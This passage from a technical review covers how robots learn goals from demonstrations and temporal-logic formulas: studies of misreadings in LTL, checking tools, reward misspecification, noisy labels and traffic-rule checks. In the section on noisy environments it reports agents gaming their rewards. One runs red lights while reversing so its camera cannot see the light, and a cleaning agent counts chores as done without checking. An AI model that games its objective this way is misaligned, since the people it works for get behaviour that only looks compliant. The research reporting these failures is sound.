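A learned reward also cannot enforce a minimum probability of success or make an open-ended formula learnable from a limited number of trials. The designer has to constrain the policy to enforce the probability, as Djeumou did, and add a deadline to the formula to make it learnable.

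## How often do people misread or miswrite specifications?

Adding a deadline means rewriting the formula, and people make mistakes when they write formulas. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began to study these mistakes after a roboticist explained LTL incorrectly at a research talk and an audience that knew some LTL didn't notice.

The researchers ran four rounds of tests between 2020 and 2022. In the first, 90 students on a university logic course wrote questions for one another, and software kept showing the questions that produced disagreement. The researchers turned the most revealing ones into a test about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. They gave it to 57 students and to 29 researchers who already knew LTL, most of whom worked in formal methods. In the last round, 11 students answered similar questions about a toy locomotive while thinking aloud. The participants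 translated English sentences into formulas, explained formulas in English, and judged whether a given trace (a sequence of labels) satisfies a formula.

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later tested more groups in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Some of their questions were about the version of LTL for finite traces, in which a formula applies to a recording that ends. The table gives the share of wrong answers in both studies.

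| Group | Writing a formula | Explaining a formula | Judging a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students, 2021 | 47% | 23% | 12% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% | 3% |
| 11 logic students thinking aloud, 2022 | 47% | 24% | 14% |
| 22 students, finite traces, 2023 | 21% | 16% | 2% |
| 18 students, finite traces, 2024 | 25% | 16% | 3% |
| 24 symposium researchers, finite traces, 2023 | 34% | 20% | 8% |
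| 31 beginners who had only read a textbook | 66% | 48% | 27% |
| 24 beginners after one lecture | 63% | 39% | 20% |

In the first three rows, the last column counts only the errors that the researchers could classify.

Writing formulas was the hardest task for every group, and it is the task a robot's designer has to do. But the rates do not estimate how often designers err in practice. The study deliberately used questions that had already caused trouble, and participants had no software to show them what their formulas meant. On the other hand, the formulas were much shorter than most robot specifications. The groups also answered different sets of questions, so small differences between rows mean little. The 28% for researchers comes from only 58 answers, and the symposium researchers initially had 15 minutes and no lesson beforehand.

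### The common misreadings

Each row below gives a formula, a common misreading of it, and a trace that satisfies one but not the other. Semicolons separate the steps of a trace, and "dark" means no light is on.

| Formula | Misreading | Trace | Formula | Misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red U green | Red stays on, but green need never come | red for ever | violated | satisfied |
| red U green | Red must go off when green comes on | red; then red and green for ever | satisfied | violated |
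| red → X X X red | Whenever red is on, it is on again three steps later | dark; red; then dark for ever | satisfied | violated |
| F(red ∧ X G ¬red) | Red is on exactly once | red; dark; red; then dark for ever | satisfied | violated |
| (red U green) ∧ F blue | Red until green, and blue after that | red and blue; green; then dark for ever | satisfied | violated |
| X X X blue | Blue is on for the next three steps | dark; dark; dark; blue; then dark for ever | satisfied | violated |

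The first misreading confuses until with weak until. About half of the 57 students made this mistake, as did 9 of the 11 who thought aloud and two of the researchers. The misreading in the second row comes from an ambiguity in English. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) compare a robot that won't leave its dock until its battery is full with one whose motor is always on until it reaches its destination. A listener expects the motor to stop on arrival, but the formula "on U destination" doesn't require that.

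When people wrote formulas, their most common error was leaving out "always". In the yard, someone who means "never touch gravel" might write ¬gravel instead of G ¬gravel. Without the G, the formula applies only to the first step, so a robot that starts on the road satisfies it even if it later drives onto gravel.

Researchers were more likely to make the "exactly once" mistake. They seemed to assume that "eventually" refers to the first time red comes on, but it can also refer to the last, so the formula is true even if red comes on several times. The correct version is (¬red) U (red ∧ X G ¬red), which keeps red off before and after the one time it comes on. In the finite-trace study, 14 people made the same mistake.

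Finite traces add further problems, which matter here because demonstrations are finite. F G green means that green eventually stays on for good in an infinite trace, but only that green is on at the last step of a finite one. Six answers gave F G green as an ordinary LTL formula for "green is on in the final state", although ordinary LTL is interpreted over infinite traces, which have no final state.

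A formula can also become almost impossible to satisfy on a finite trace. G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)) requires that whenever red is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the one after. On an infinite trace, red can keep alternating forever. On a finite trace, each appearance of red requires another two steps later, so only a trace without any red satisfies the formula. Seven answers missed this. If "red" stood for "parcel delivered", a learner using this formula would reject every demonstration containing a delivery.

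### Slips in published work

Researchers make similar mistakes in their own papers. For example, Djeumou and colleagues write that their vehicle's formula, (¬gravel) U goal, does not necessarily require the robot to reach the goal, but only to avoid gravel on the way if it does.

Their own definitions contradict this. They define "eventually p" as "true U p", and since "true" always holds, this works only if until requires its second part to happen. Otherwise a robot that never reached the goal would satisfy "eventually goal". Their formula therefore requires the robot to arrive. Their description fits a different formula, F goal → ((¬gravel) U goal), which is also more permissive than weak until:

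| Behaviour | Standard until | Weak until | Their description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the road to the goal | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Takes the gravel to the goal | violated | violated | violated |
| Parks on the road for ever | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| Drives around on gravel for ever | violated | violated | satisfied |

The algorithm follows the standard definition, so the error in the explanation doesn't affect the experiment. But someone who rebuilt the system from the explanation could end up with a robot that meets its specification by not moving.

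Greenman and colleagues also found the mistaken reading of "eventually" in a published robotics paper and in talks. In Watanabe and colleagues' cocktail-making test, the published formula for the order of the liquors covered only the next step.

The 2022 study of misconceptions also contains a mistake. It describes one participant error, (G red) U ¬red, as unsatisfiable. But under the definition in the paper's appendix, any trace that starts with red off satisfies the formula, because ¬red is already true at the first step.

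### Can people check a robot's specification?

People can read a formula more easily than a neural network's parameters, and researchers often give this as a reason to use formulas. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic specifications as interpretable or transparent. None had tested that claim on people other than the authors.

They therefore ran a test with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from formal methods research groups. The participants saw a grid map for a game of capture the flag, in which the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into a red player. They also saw an STL specification for the blue team's movements, and had to choose one of three answers:

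- Every plan that satisfies the specification wins the game.
- No plan can satisfy the specification.
- Some plans satisfy the specification but lose.

Each person answered practice questions with feedback, then judged 30 cases from a pool of 60, earning more money for more correct answers. They got 45% right on average. Half of the cases in the pool were valid, so always answering "every plan wins" would have scored about 50%.

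Participants usually recognised valid specifications, but they were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. They also reanalysed the trace judgements from the 2022 LTL study and found signs of the same bias, with mismatches harder to recognise than matches. For a robot, wrongly approving a specification is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because the approved specification can allow an accident.

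Some participants saw a case as a raw formula, others as indented English text or a decision tree. They tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy. Since the text replaced every symbol with words, unfamiliar notation can't explain all the errors. The length and nesting of the specification had no significant effect either, although all the specifications were fairly short.

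People who rated themselves as more familiar with formal methods scored higher on average, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and scores varied widely among the 13 people in the most familiar group. These 13 were also very confident, and no less so when they were wrong, so their confidence was no guide to whether a specification was safe. The other 49 were slightly less confident in their wrong answers, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice.

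The study had only 13 participants, and none of them had worked with this game before. Their task was also harder than matching a formula to one trace, because they had to consider every plan the formula allows. Software is good at this. If someone writes down what counts as winning, a model checker can search for a plan that satisfies the specification but loses. It can't determine whether the written winning condition is what the person wanted, so people have to judge that themselves.

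The air-combat formulas that Shah and colleagues inferred contained surplus conditions, which an expert could in principle find and delete. But Siu's participants were bad at a closely related task, so it would be unwise to rely on experts to do this without testing whether they can.

### Patterns, clearer words and a tutor

One remedy is to let people fill in the blanks of a ready-made formula, called a specification pattern. For example, "whenever ___ happens, ___ eventually follows" becomes G(a → F b). Dwyer and colleagues published a well-known collection in 1999, and Menghi and colleagues later derived patterns for robot missions from hundreds of requirements written in ordinary language. Patterns should prevent some errors, such as a forgotten "always". But the designer still has to choose the right one, and it is easy to confuse the pattern for visiting places in order with the one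 for visiting them in strict order. Greenman and colleagues point out that such collections record how people normally use temporal logic, not what they misunderstand. The number of requirements behind a collection therefore doesn't show how many errors it prevents.

Changing a language's keywords is simpler. The students in 2021 used a language in which "after" meant "in the next state". Some wrote "Red after (not Red)", as one would in English. The software accepted this because it silently inserted an "and" between neighbouring terms. For the 2022 round, the researchers renamed the operator "next_state", and their data suggest this helped. The board of Alloy, the modelling tool on which the language was based, also agreed to insert "and" only at line breaks.

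Training can target particular misconceptions. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor that creates wrong answer options by changing a correct formula to match known misconceptions. If the correct answer is G(engine → F headlight), one wrong option leaves out the G and another leaves out the F. The option a learner picks indicates what they have misunderstood. After five wrong answers, the tutor explains the learner's most likely misconception and keeps generating questions that test for it.

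By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. A misplaced or missing "always" was again the most common problem, accounting for 29% of the wrong answers. These figures don't show whether the tutor reduces mistakes. In their 2026 talk, the developers modelled how the chance of a correct answer depends on the number of questions answered, allowing for differences between students and formulas. Without a comparison group, such a model can't show whether the tutor works better than ordinary practice.

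The tutor's published rules also have a gap in how they handle the confusion with weak until. The rule for it turns "a U b" into "(a U b) and F b", but a U b already requires b to happen, so the two formulas are equivalent and the new one can't serve as a wrong answer. The tutor's statistics may therefore understate how common this misconception is.

### Judging examples instead of formulas

People are much better at judging single traces than at writing formulas. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, use this in a tool called PICK:

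1. The user describes the rule in English.
2. A language model writes several candidate formulas, to which the software can add variants based on known misconceptions.
3. The software finds two traces on which the remaining candidates differ, and the user accepts or rejects each one.
4. A candidate drops out when it conflicts with two of the user's verdicts. The process repeats until one candidate with at least one accepted trace is left, or none.

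PICK is similar to Roy and Huang's method, but it tolerates one mistaken verdict per formula, and its developers tested it on people instead of a simulated teacher.

The participants in the LTL test had essentially no knowledge of the logic. They chose among formulas that people had written in the misconception studies, so the wrong candidates were realistic. They needed a median of 8 verdicts to choose among three candidates, 10 for seven and 13 for nine. With PICK, they matched the accuracy of people trained in LTL, though the error rates reported above for trained people suggest that this was not a very high standard. PICK also significantly improved accuracy in similar tests with access-control policies and with regular expressions (patterns that describe text).

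The method can only choose among its candidate formulas. If all of them are wrong, the user may reject every one, which at least gives a warning. But a wrong formula can also survive if the traces shown don't expose its mistake.

### Translation by language models

A designer can also ask a language model to translate an English requirement and use the answer directly. In their 2026 talk, Prasad and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. The sentence is "The red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first", and the faulty translation is

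red ∧ F G ¬red.

This requires red to be on at the first step, which the sentence doesn't require. It also allows red to come on many times before it finally stays off, which the sentence forbids. Researchers made a similar mistake with the same sentence.

The developers of PICK also asked GPT-5, in September 2025, for a regular expression that recognises valid dates in day-month-year form. Its first answer put the month before the day, so it rejects 31-12-2025. When they asked for a version that also checks whether the date exists, GPT-5 gave a much longer expression that accepts "29" on its own because of a misplaced bracket. People also misplace brackets in LTL formulas. These examples show what can go wrong but not how often, and newer models may well avoid these errors.

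Even a model with a perfect command of LTL couldn't resolve ambiguous requests by translation alone. For example, "no gravel until you get there" doesn't specify whether a robot that never arrives is acceptable. The user can settle this by answering a question, or by choosing between the two formulas after seeing a trace of a parked robot that shows how they differ.

### Would a hand-written reward be any better?

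Designers who avoid formulas often write a reward by hand, and they make mistakes with this too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth and colleagues (2023) observed reinforcement learning experts designing rewards for a small simulated world, in which an agent had to keep itself fed but could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The experts tended to consider how good each situation was by itself. But a learner maximises the sum of rewards over time, so a sensible-looking ranking of situations can still describe the wrong task. Suppose being fed earns 1 point per step and having drunk enough earns 0.5. If the food is far from the water, the agent may earn more by staying at the water for ever.

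The flag-collecting robot described by Kwon and colleagues had a similar fault, since it earned more reward by picking up one flag early than by collecting both later. Booth and colleagues also found that experts tuned their rewards to one learning algorithm, and that such rewards can work poorly with another.

These experiments used different people and tasks from the LTL studies, so they can't show which language leads to fewer mistakes. Formulas have the practical advantage that software can compare two of them and produce a trace that satisfies one but not the other, which a person can judge in seconds. To find out what behavior a reward leads to, the designer usually has to compute or train a policy first.

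None of these studies asked participants to provide both a formula and demonstrations. In the experiments on combined methods described so far, the researchers generally wrote the formulas themselves. It is therefore unknown how often an ordinary user's formula would disagree with their own demonstrations, or whether performing the task would help them notice a mistake.

Designers can check a formula by running the demonstrations through it. This can catch a formula that is too strict, because some correct demonstrations will violate it. But in the 2022 study, about half of the errors people made when writing formulas involved "always", which they usually left out, or some other missing condition. These errors normally make a formula too weak, so correct demonstrations still satisfy it. For example, a careful drive along the road satisfies both G ¬gravel and the mistaken ¬gravel, so the designer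 would have to look at a bad drive to see the difference.

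## What happens when the formula, or the robot's reading of it, is wrong?

If a designer leaves the "always" operator out of the formula for "never touch gravel", the formula is too weak to exclude either route on the new map, so the reward is ambiguous again. Software that checks the formula will still report a 100% chance of success.

A formula can also be too strict. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes a car whose lane is blocked by a broken-down vehicle. If the car's formula forbids leaving the lane, it has to wait behind the obstacle. The designer could add an exception, but Halder and colleagues note that listing every combination of conflicting rules in advance is often intractable.

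Other formulas can be satisfied trivially. "Every pickup is followed by a delivery" is true of a robot that never picks anything up. It is also true of any recording without a pickup, so such a recording gives no evidence that the demonstrator follows the rule. Adding "and at least one pickup happens" makes the formula false in both cases.

Finally, the formula may be right while the detectors that supply its propositions are wrong. If a camera labels gravel as road, the robot drives over the gravel and its automaton still ends in the "done" state.

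### A conflict with numbers

Suppose 2 of 10 demonstrations in the yard cross the gravel. A learner that must match this rate needs a policy that crosses with probability 0.2. If "no gravel until goal" must also hold with probability at least 0.9, the policy can cross with probability at most 0.1, so no policy can meet both requirements.

The conflict may be due to chance, which is worth checking first. A driver who crosses on 10% of trips in the long run just meets the requirement, but will cross at least twice in ten trips about 26% of the time. More recordings might make the conflict disappear.

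If it is real, the learned reward can be badly wrong. Djeumou's algorithm adjusts the reward until the policy's gravel count matches that of the demonstrations. Here the formula holds the policy at 10%, so the algorithm keeps making gravel more attractive. It stops only when the reward for crossing gravel outweighs the penalty for missing the threshold. With a penalty of 10 points per unit of missing probability, this happens on the training map at w = −1.77, when each gravel cell earns the robot 0.77 points. The robot then crosses 20% of the time, so the formula is violated anyway. Without the formula, the same demonstrations give w = −0.10.

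This calculation for the yard shows that a formula meant to keep a robot off gravel can produce a reward for seeking gravel, though it is not an experimental result. The conflict is plausible because the person who drove the Warthog often crossed gravel.

### Lowering, weighing or ranking the requirements

The simplest solution is to lower the threshold to 0.8. The policy can then satisfy the formula and match the demonstrations, but it may cross gravel on one trip in five, on any map. If the two crossings were mistakes, the robot copies them. The reward also stays ambiguous, because every w of −0.10 or less now fits.

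A designer can instead subtract a penalty for violations and let the learner find a compromise. This always gives an answer, but somebody has to decide how large the penalty should be. Halder and colleagues point out that penalty weights depend heavily on the situation and are easy to misinterpret.

Ranking the requirements avoids having to decide how much a violation of one rule counts against a violation of another. The planner minimises violations of the most important rule first, then uses the next rule only to choose among the plans that remain. In the example of the blocked lane, avoiding a collision comes first. The best collision-free trajectory passes the broken-down vehicle and then returns to the original lane.

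Standard optimisers need a single number to minimise, but when violation scores are continuous, generally no single number can rank trajectories by the most important rule first, then the next. Halder and colleagues therefore divide each score into levels and combine the levels into one number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. Suppose the rules are "no collision", "return to the lane" and "make progress", in that order, and each has violation levels from 0 to 9. A slow trajectory that satisfies the first two rules might score 003, a faster one that never returns to the lane 041, and one that hits another vehicle 600. The method does the same with binary digits.

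The drawback of ranking rules is that no improvement in a lower rule can compensate for even one extra level of violation in a higher one. If "no gravel" ranks above "reach the goal", a robot will abandon its delivery to avoid a single gravel cell. In the yard conflict, ranking the formula first limits crossings to 10% and ranking the demonstrations first allows 20%, but neither order helps explain why the person crossed.

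### Planning with several formulas at once

When it is unclear which formula is right, a robot can keep a probability for each candidate. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, compare four ways to plan with such a distribution:

- Satisfy only the most likely formula.
- Satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- Add up the probabilities of the satisfied formulas, subtract those of the violated ones, and maximise the result. They call this minimum regret.
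- Do the same, but only with the likeliest formulas, adding them until their total probability reaches a chosen level.

The choice of criterion matters most when no behaviour satisfies every candidate formula. In one example, two formulas with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 forbid the robot from visiting a place, while a third, with probability 0.8, requires it to go there. Satisfying as many formulas as possible means avoiding the place, but minimising regret means visiting it.

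The test of the method on the dinner-table task used 25 candidate formulas that earlier software had inferred from 30 demonstrations. The true formula was only the fourth most likely. A robot arm set the table 20 times under each of three criteria, one of them at two levels, and a simulation ran 20,000 times.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Robot runs with violations | Simulated runs with violations | Different orders in simulation |
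|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely formula | 1 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Likeliest formulas, at least 70% in total | 3 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Likeliest formulas, at least 90% in total | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the true ordering constraints, so the robot that relied on it broke that constraint in about half of the simulated runs. Using just three formulas prevented nearly all of these errors, but it made the robot less flexible. The minimum-regret policy used fewer than a third of the 6,720 correct orders, and it needed an automaton with 3,025 states instead of 193.

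In the earlier dinner-table study, one demonstration that broke a rule cancelled four that obeyed it. With the same settings in the yard, eight careful drives and two gravel drives cancel exactly, so the probability of "never touch gravel" stays at its initial 80%. If the only alternative is "just reach the goal", a robot that stays on the road satisfies both candidates and scores 1. A robot that crosses the gravel satisfies only the second and scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A robot that minimizes regret therefore stays off the gravel completely, even though the demonstrators crossed it on a fifth of their drives.

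A robot that obeys many candidate formulas may also obey rules that nobody intended. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) address this by having the robot perform the run it is least sure is acceptable and ask the teacher to judge it. When people taught a robot to set a table this way, its final distribution over formulas had an average similarity of 0.86 to the true specification, where 1 is a perfect match. The method assumes that the teacher's demonstrations and judgements contain no mistakes, so it would need changes to handle a driver who sometimes makes them.

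### A wrong assumption about the driver

Even with a correct formula, the learner can misinterpret the demonstrations. Suppose it knows that the driver loses 1 point per cell and has to infer w from the same ten drives. It uses the maximum entropy model, but divides each return by β, a measure of how erratic the driver is. With β = 1, two crossings in ten imply w = −0.10, a slight liking for gravel. With β = 5, they imply w = 0.82, a clear dislike that the driver often failed to act on. On the new map, the gravel scores higher under the first reward and the road scores higher under the second, and the ten drives don't show which β is right.

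Skalse and Abate call this kind of error misspecification. Most IRL algorithms assume that people weigh risks neutrally and discount the future at a constant rate per step, although behavioural research contradicts both assumptions. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong model of the demonstrator caused large errors in the learned reward, and in which a better model reduced them. Learning the demonstrator model and the reward together from the same behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because a learner that selects the simplest combined explanation can choose one that fits the behaviour but gets the preferences wrong.

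They argue that any realistic model of people will contain errors, so it is important to know how much error an algorithm can tolerate. Errors matter less if the robot only has to imitate the driver than if the reward is supposed to capture what the driver wants.

A formula can itself cause misspecification, because it may also encode an assumption about which routes the driver was free to take. Skalse and Abate mention earlier work showing that errors about a person's available choices can make the inferred reward catastrophically wrong. In the yard, a learner that wrongly assumes the driver knew of a strict gravel rule would attribute careful drives to the rule and learn nothing from them about the driver's own dislike of gravel.

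### When the robot misreads the situation

An automaton can make a small labelling error permanent. Suppose a camera mistakes a road cell for gravel 10% of the time, independently for each cell. On a clean drive over five road cells, the chance of at least one mistake is 41%. A single mistake moves the automaton to "spoiled", and it stays there.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of tracking a reward machine's memory state when the detectors are unreliable. The first treats the detector's best guess as the truth. The second keeps a probability for each memory state and updates it at every step, as if each reading were independent of the last. The third trains a network to predict the memory state directly from the whole history.

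In a simulated driving task, an agent using the first method learned to run red lights by reversing through the junction. It lost points for crossing on red, but its camera faced forward, so it couldn't see the light while reversing. Because the light was red less than half the time, the best guess was then always "no violation".

The second method avoided this but failed in a mining task, where a robot had to dig up gold and deliver it but could not reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. At one spot, it estimated a 30% chance of gold. After digging there twice, it raised its estimate that it had found gold to 1 − 0.7² = 51%. The second dig added no information, since the spot either contains gold or it doesn't. Because the estimate rose anyway, the robot learned to dig repeatedly in the same place.

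A cleaning agent made the same mistake in a kitchen task. Each chore had a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the agent could check only by entering the kitchen. Waiting outside for ten steps raised its estimate for each chore to 98%, so it often satisfied the task by its own estimate without ever going in.

In all four test environments, the third method learned almost as well as an agent with perfect labels. However, it had to be trained for each task on recordings marked with the true memory states, about 2,000 runs in each of the three larger environments. Events that are rare in such recordings, which may include the most dangerous ones, remain hard to recognise. All the agents also received correct rewards during training, whereas a robot that learns from demonstrations does not.

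A general-purpose vision model can replace some of the specialised training. In the driving task, GPT-4o labelled nearly as well as a network trained for the purpose. Better labels make each reading more accurate, but they don't prevent the same evidence from being counted twice.

Labelling errors also affect software that infers the reward machine. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) accounts for the noise during learning instead of cleaning up the labels first. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) replaces each recording that has uncertain labels with several that have definite labels, sampled according to the label probabilities.

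*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) goes further and learns the labels and the automaton together. Its network receives an agent's raw observations (coordinates or images) and rewards. It assigns probabilities to labels, memory states and rewards, then adjusts all of them until the predicted rewards match the real ones. Agents that used these memory states generally did better than agents that used a recurrent network as memory. The advantage was largest in tasks with something to avoid, probably because a violation was penalised immediately. Allowing 30 memory states instead of 5 made little difference, but the researchers gave the network the correct number of labels, which a user might not know.

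Their network also updates its memory state one step at a time from the current label probabilities, so it could count the same evidence twice, like the cleaning agent. A person who wants to add a written rule about gravel would first have to find out which label stands for gravel, as with the labels that Shehab's method learns.

### Recorded driving as an alarm

If good demonstrations keep violating a formula, there is an error somewhere, perhaps in the formula or in the robot's reading of it. Traffic rules are a good test of how useful violations are for detecting such errors, because there are precise recordings of thousands of people driving under rules they are supposed to know.

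Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, translated German motorway rules into LTL and checked them on recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China. They used the recordings to find and correct faulty definitions of some propositions. They suggest that a violation rate near 100% probably indicates an error in the formula. After the corrections, drivers in the German recordings were still too close to the vehicle in front about 8% of the time, and roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind.

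Violation rates in the middle are harder to interpret. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, checked more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them from recordings of German motorways:

| Rule | Vehicles that complied throughout |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Obey the speed limits | 77.92% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.93% |
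| No passing on the right, with exceptions | 99.17% |
| Don't impede traffic | 99.79% |
| No stopping | 100% |
| No U-turns or reversing | 100% |
| Leave an emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All of these rules | 36.56% |

A learner that had to match these drivers and also keep a safe distance with probability 0.9 would face the same conflict as in the yard. Discarding every driver who broke a rule would remove 63% of the demonstrations. The violation rates for the individual rules add up to about 65%, so hardly any driver broke more than one, and most of the discarded drivers would be good examples of all the other rules.

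The low figure for safe distance could mean that people drive too close or that the formula requires too much distance. German law requires enough distance to stop even if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, but doesn't give a number. For two cars at 108 km/h, the formula used by Maierhofer and colleagues requires about 11 metres with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, and about 32 metres with the 1 second that Esterle and colleagues assumed. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) represents the same law with a three-second rule, and that rule requires 90 metres. An alarm based on any of these formulas depends heavily on a number that the researchers chose.

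The 8% and 37% figures from the two LTL-style studies don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Esterle and colleagues report the share of time spent too close, while Maierhofer and colleagues count a vehicle as violating the rule if it was too close even once.

An apparent rule violation can be a detection error. Bogdoll and colleagues scored American drivers from 0 to 1 on how well they kept their distance and obeyed speed limits, without using temporal logic. The averages were 0.867 for distance and 0.967 for speed limits. Many of the very worst distance scores came from errors in the data, where the recording software had detected overlapping vehicles.

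The error can also come from the law that the formulas encode. Esterle and colleagues found that German law gives traffic on the main carriageway the right of way but also requires drivers to let others merge in turn when a lane ends. The law does not make the second rule an exception to the first, so any driver in that situation breaks one of the two formulas.

A formula that is trivially satisfied, like one that is too weak, produces no violations that would reveal the problem. The 100% for emergency lanes is an example, because no congestion occurred in the recordings. The 100% for U-turns is different, because drivers could have made U-turns and didn't. Esterle and colleagues separate such cases by splitting each rule into a condition and a requirement, and counting violations only while the condition holds. Unsafe lane changes take up very little of the total recording time because each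 lasts only a moment, but they account for one in four lane changes. Reporting how often the condition occurred would also show that the emergency-lane rule had never been tested.

Companies can run the same kind of check while a car is driving. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an onboard monitor that checked 20 automated driving systems against requirements derived from traffic law, on real roads with simulated traffic. Such a monitor can detect when behaviour conflicts with the formula, but a person still has to work out which of them is wrong. In the yard, the quickest way to find out is to ask the driver why they crossed the gravel.

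## Do combined methods hold up in environments unlike the demonstrations?

Once the driver has explained the gravel crossings, the designer can correct the formula and train the robot again. Good behaviour in the training yard still won't show that the robot has the right goal, because rewards A and B both lead it to the road there. A convincing test needs a changed environment where the rival goals lead to different behaviour, a baseline with the same information, and a measure that distinguishes failures caused by a wrong goal from those caused by a lack of skill.

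### What a test has to separate

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built such environments for agents that learn from rewards. In one, a simulated mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner during training. For testing, the researchers moved the cheese and scored the agents separately for reaching the cheese and for reaching the corner. A low cheese score alone could have meant that the mouse was lost. After ordinary training, the agents scored well for reaching the corner but badly for reaching the cheese, unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. Because some test mazes had no solution, the fair maximum was the score of agents trained only on mazes with moved cheese.

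Chance can distort the result too, because an agent that ignores a coin may still bump into it. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin in their video game. They counted deaths and stuck agents separately, though only on training levels.

Shah and colleagues also require that the agent can pursue the intended goal in the new setting, or can learn to with little extra training. In one of their games, shields protect the agent from monsters, but only apples earn points. An agent trained on 25-step games kept collecting shields in 200-step games, even after it had destroyed the monsters. An agent trained on 100-step games behaved correctly, so the same kind of agent could learn the intended goal.

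The natural way to test the yard robot is on the new map. If it crosses gravel to reach its destination, that suggests it has the wrong goal, whereas never arriving suggests it lacks skill. But a robot with the right goal might also slip onto the gravel, so the experimenter should train another robot on the same map with the correct reward. If that robot touches gravel just as often, the learned reward isn't the cause.

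The choice of baseline matters because the formula "no gravel until goal" already excludes the wrong route, so a learner with both the formula and recordings should touch less gravel than one with only recordings. Comparing the combined learner with one that has only the formula would show what the recordings add. The test map should also include a choice that the formula leaves open, such as two roads, one of which passes a busy doorway. Otherwise, the learned reward could be badly wrong without affecting the score.

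### Searching for the rule behind the demonstrations

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) tested learned formulas in environments that differed considerably from those in the demonstrations. Its learner is given the task reward, such as points for being near a goal, and has to find the rule that kept the demonstrators from earning more. It writes the rule in truncated LTL, a version of LTL for finite trajectories in which each basic condition compares a measurement with a threshold.

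The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. A genetic search looks for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that as many runs of the earlier policies as possible violate. It starts with simple formulas, such as "always p" and "p until q", and with random larger ones. It then swaps parts between the best formulas, changes or removes parts, and tunes the thresholds. Larger formulas lose points.
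2. Constrained reinforcement learning trains a policy in the product model to earn as much task reward as possible while satisfying the new formula. The runs of this policy then serve as further bad examples for the search.

At the end, the algorithm keeps the formula whose policy chooses actions most like the demonstrators'. As in Zhou and Li's method, the learner generates the bad examples missing from the demonstrations. But a formula's score drops to zero if any demonstration violates it, so one careless drive over gravel would eliminate "no gravel until goal". The demonstrations in these experiments contained no violations.

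| Task | True rule | Demonstrations | New environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | An area 1.5 times as large, with regions that differ in number, size and position |
| Navigation 2 | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | As above |
| Wiping | Press on the surface between two points, and stay off it elsewhere | 100 | Wavy surfaces |
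| Peg insertion | Keep the peg against the hole once it is tilted far enough, and against the gripper until it is fully in | 100 | Holes tilted by 45° or 90° either way, instead of at most 10° |

The researchers reused only the learned formula in the new environments. In each one, they trained a new policy to maximise the task reward subject to that formula. A failure could therefore come from a wrong formula or from training the new policy.

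ILCL had the lowest violation rates of all the methods in the training environments, but it still broke the true rule in up to 32.5% of runs on the first navigation task. In the new environments, the five baselines broke the true rules in more than 85.9% of runs, except for Hier-AIRL on the wiping task. Hier-AIRL, a form of IRL that divides a task into stages, often got stuck at the starting point on that task and earned little reward. Its low violation rate doesn't show that it learned a better goal, because a robot that hardly moves breaks few rules.

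The baselines had features related to the true rules, but the comparison wasn't equal. Three of them learn constraints on single states and actions, without the memory required for rules about order. The other two had to learn the task reward, which ILCL was given, although they received extra features to help. The gap therefore reflects the value of memory and a known reward, as well as the search for formulas.

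### Why the peg insertions broke the rule

ILCL also did best on peg insertion, but it violated the true rule in 63.3% of runs in the new environments. Cho and colleagues give two reasons. First, a run counts as a violation if it breaks the rule at even one time step, and the average size of the violations was very small. Second, the constrained training turns the formula into a penalty and adjusts the penalty's weight, which in a new environment can produce a policy that gains task reward by breaking the rule.

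The first reason is hard to assess because the size of a violation depends on the units. The true formula limits the distance between the peg and the gripper's jaw to 0.0053. A run with twice that distance would violate the condition by 0.0053, which looks tiny next to a violation measured in degrees.

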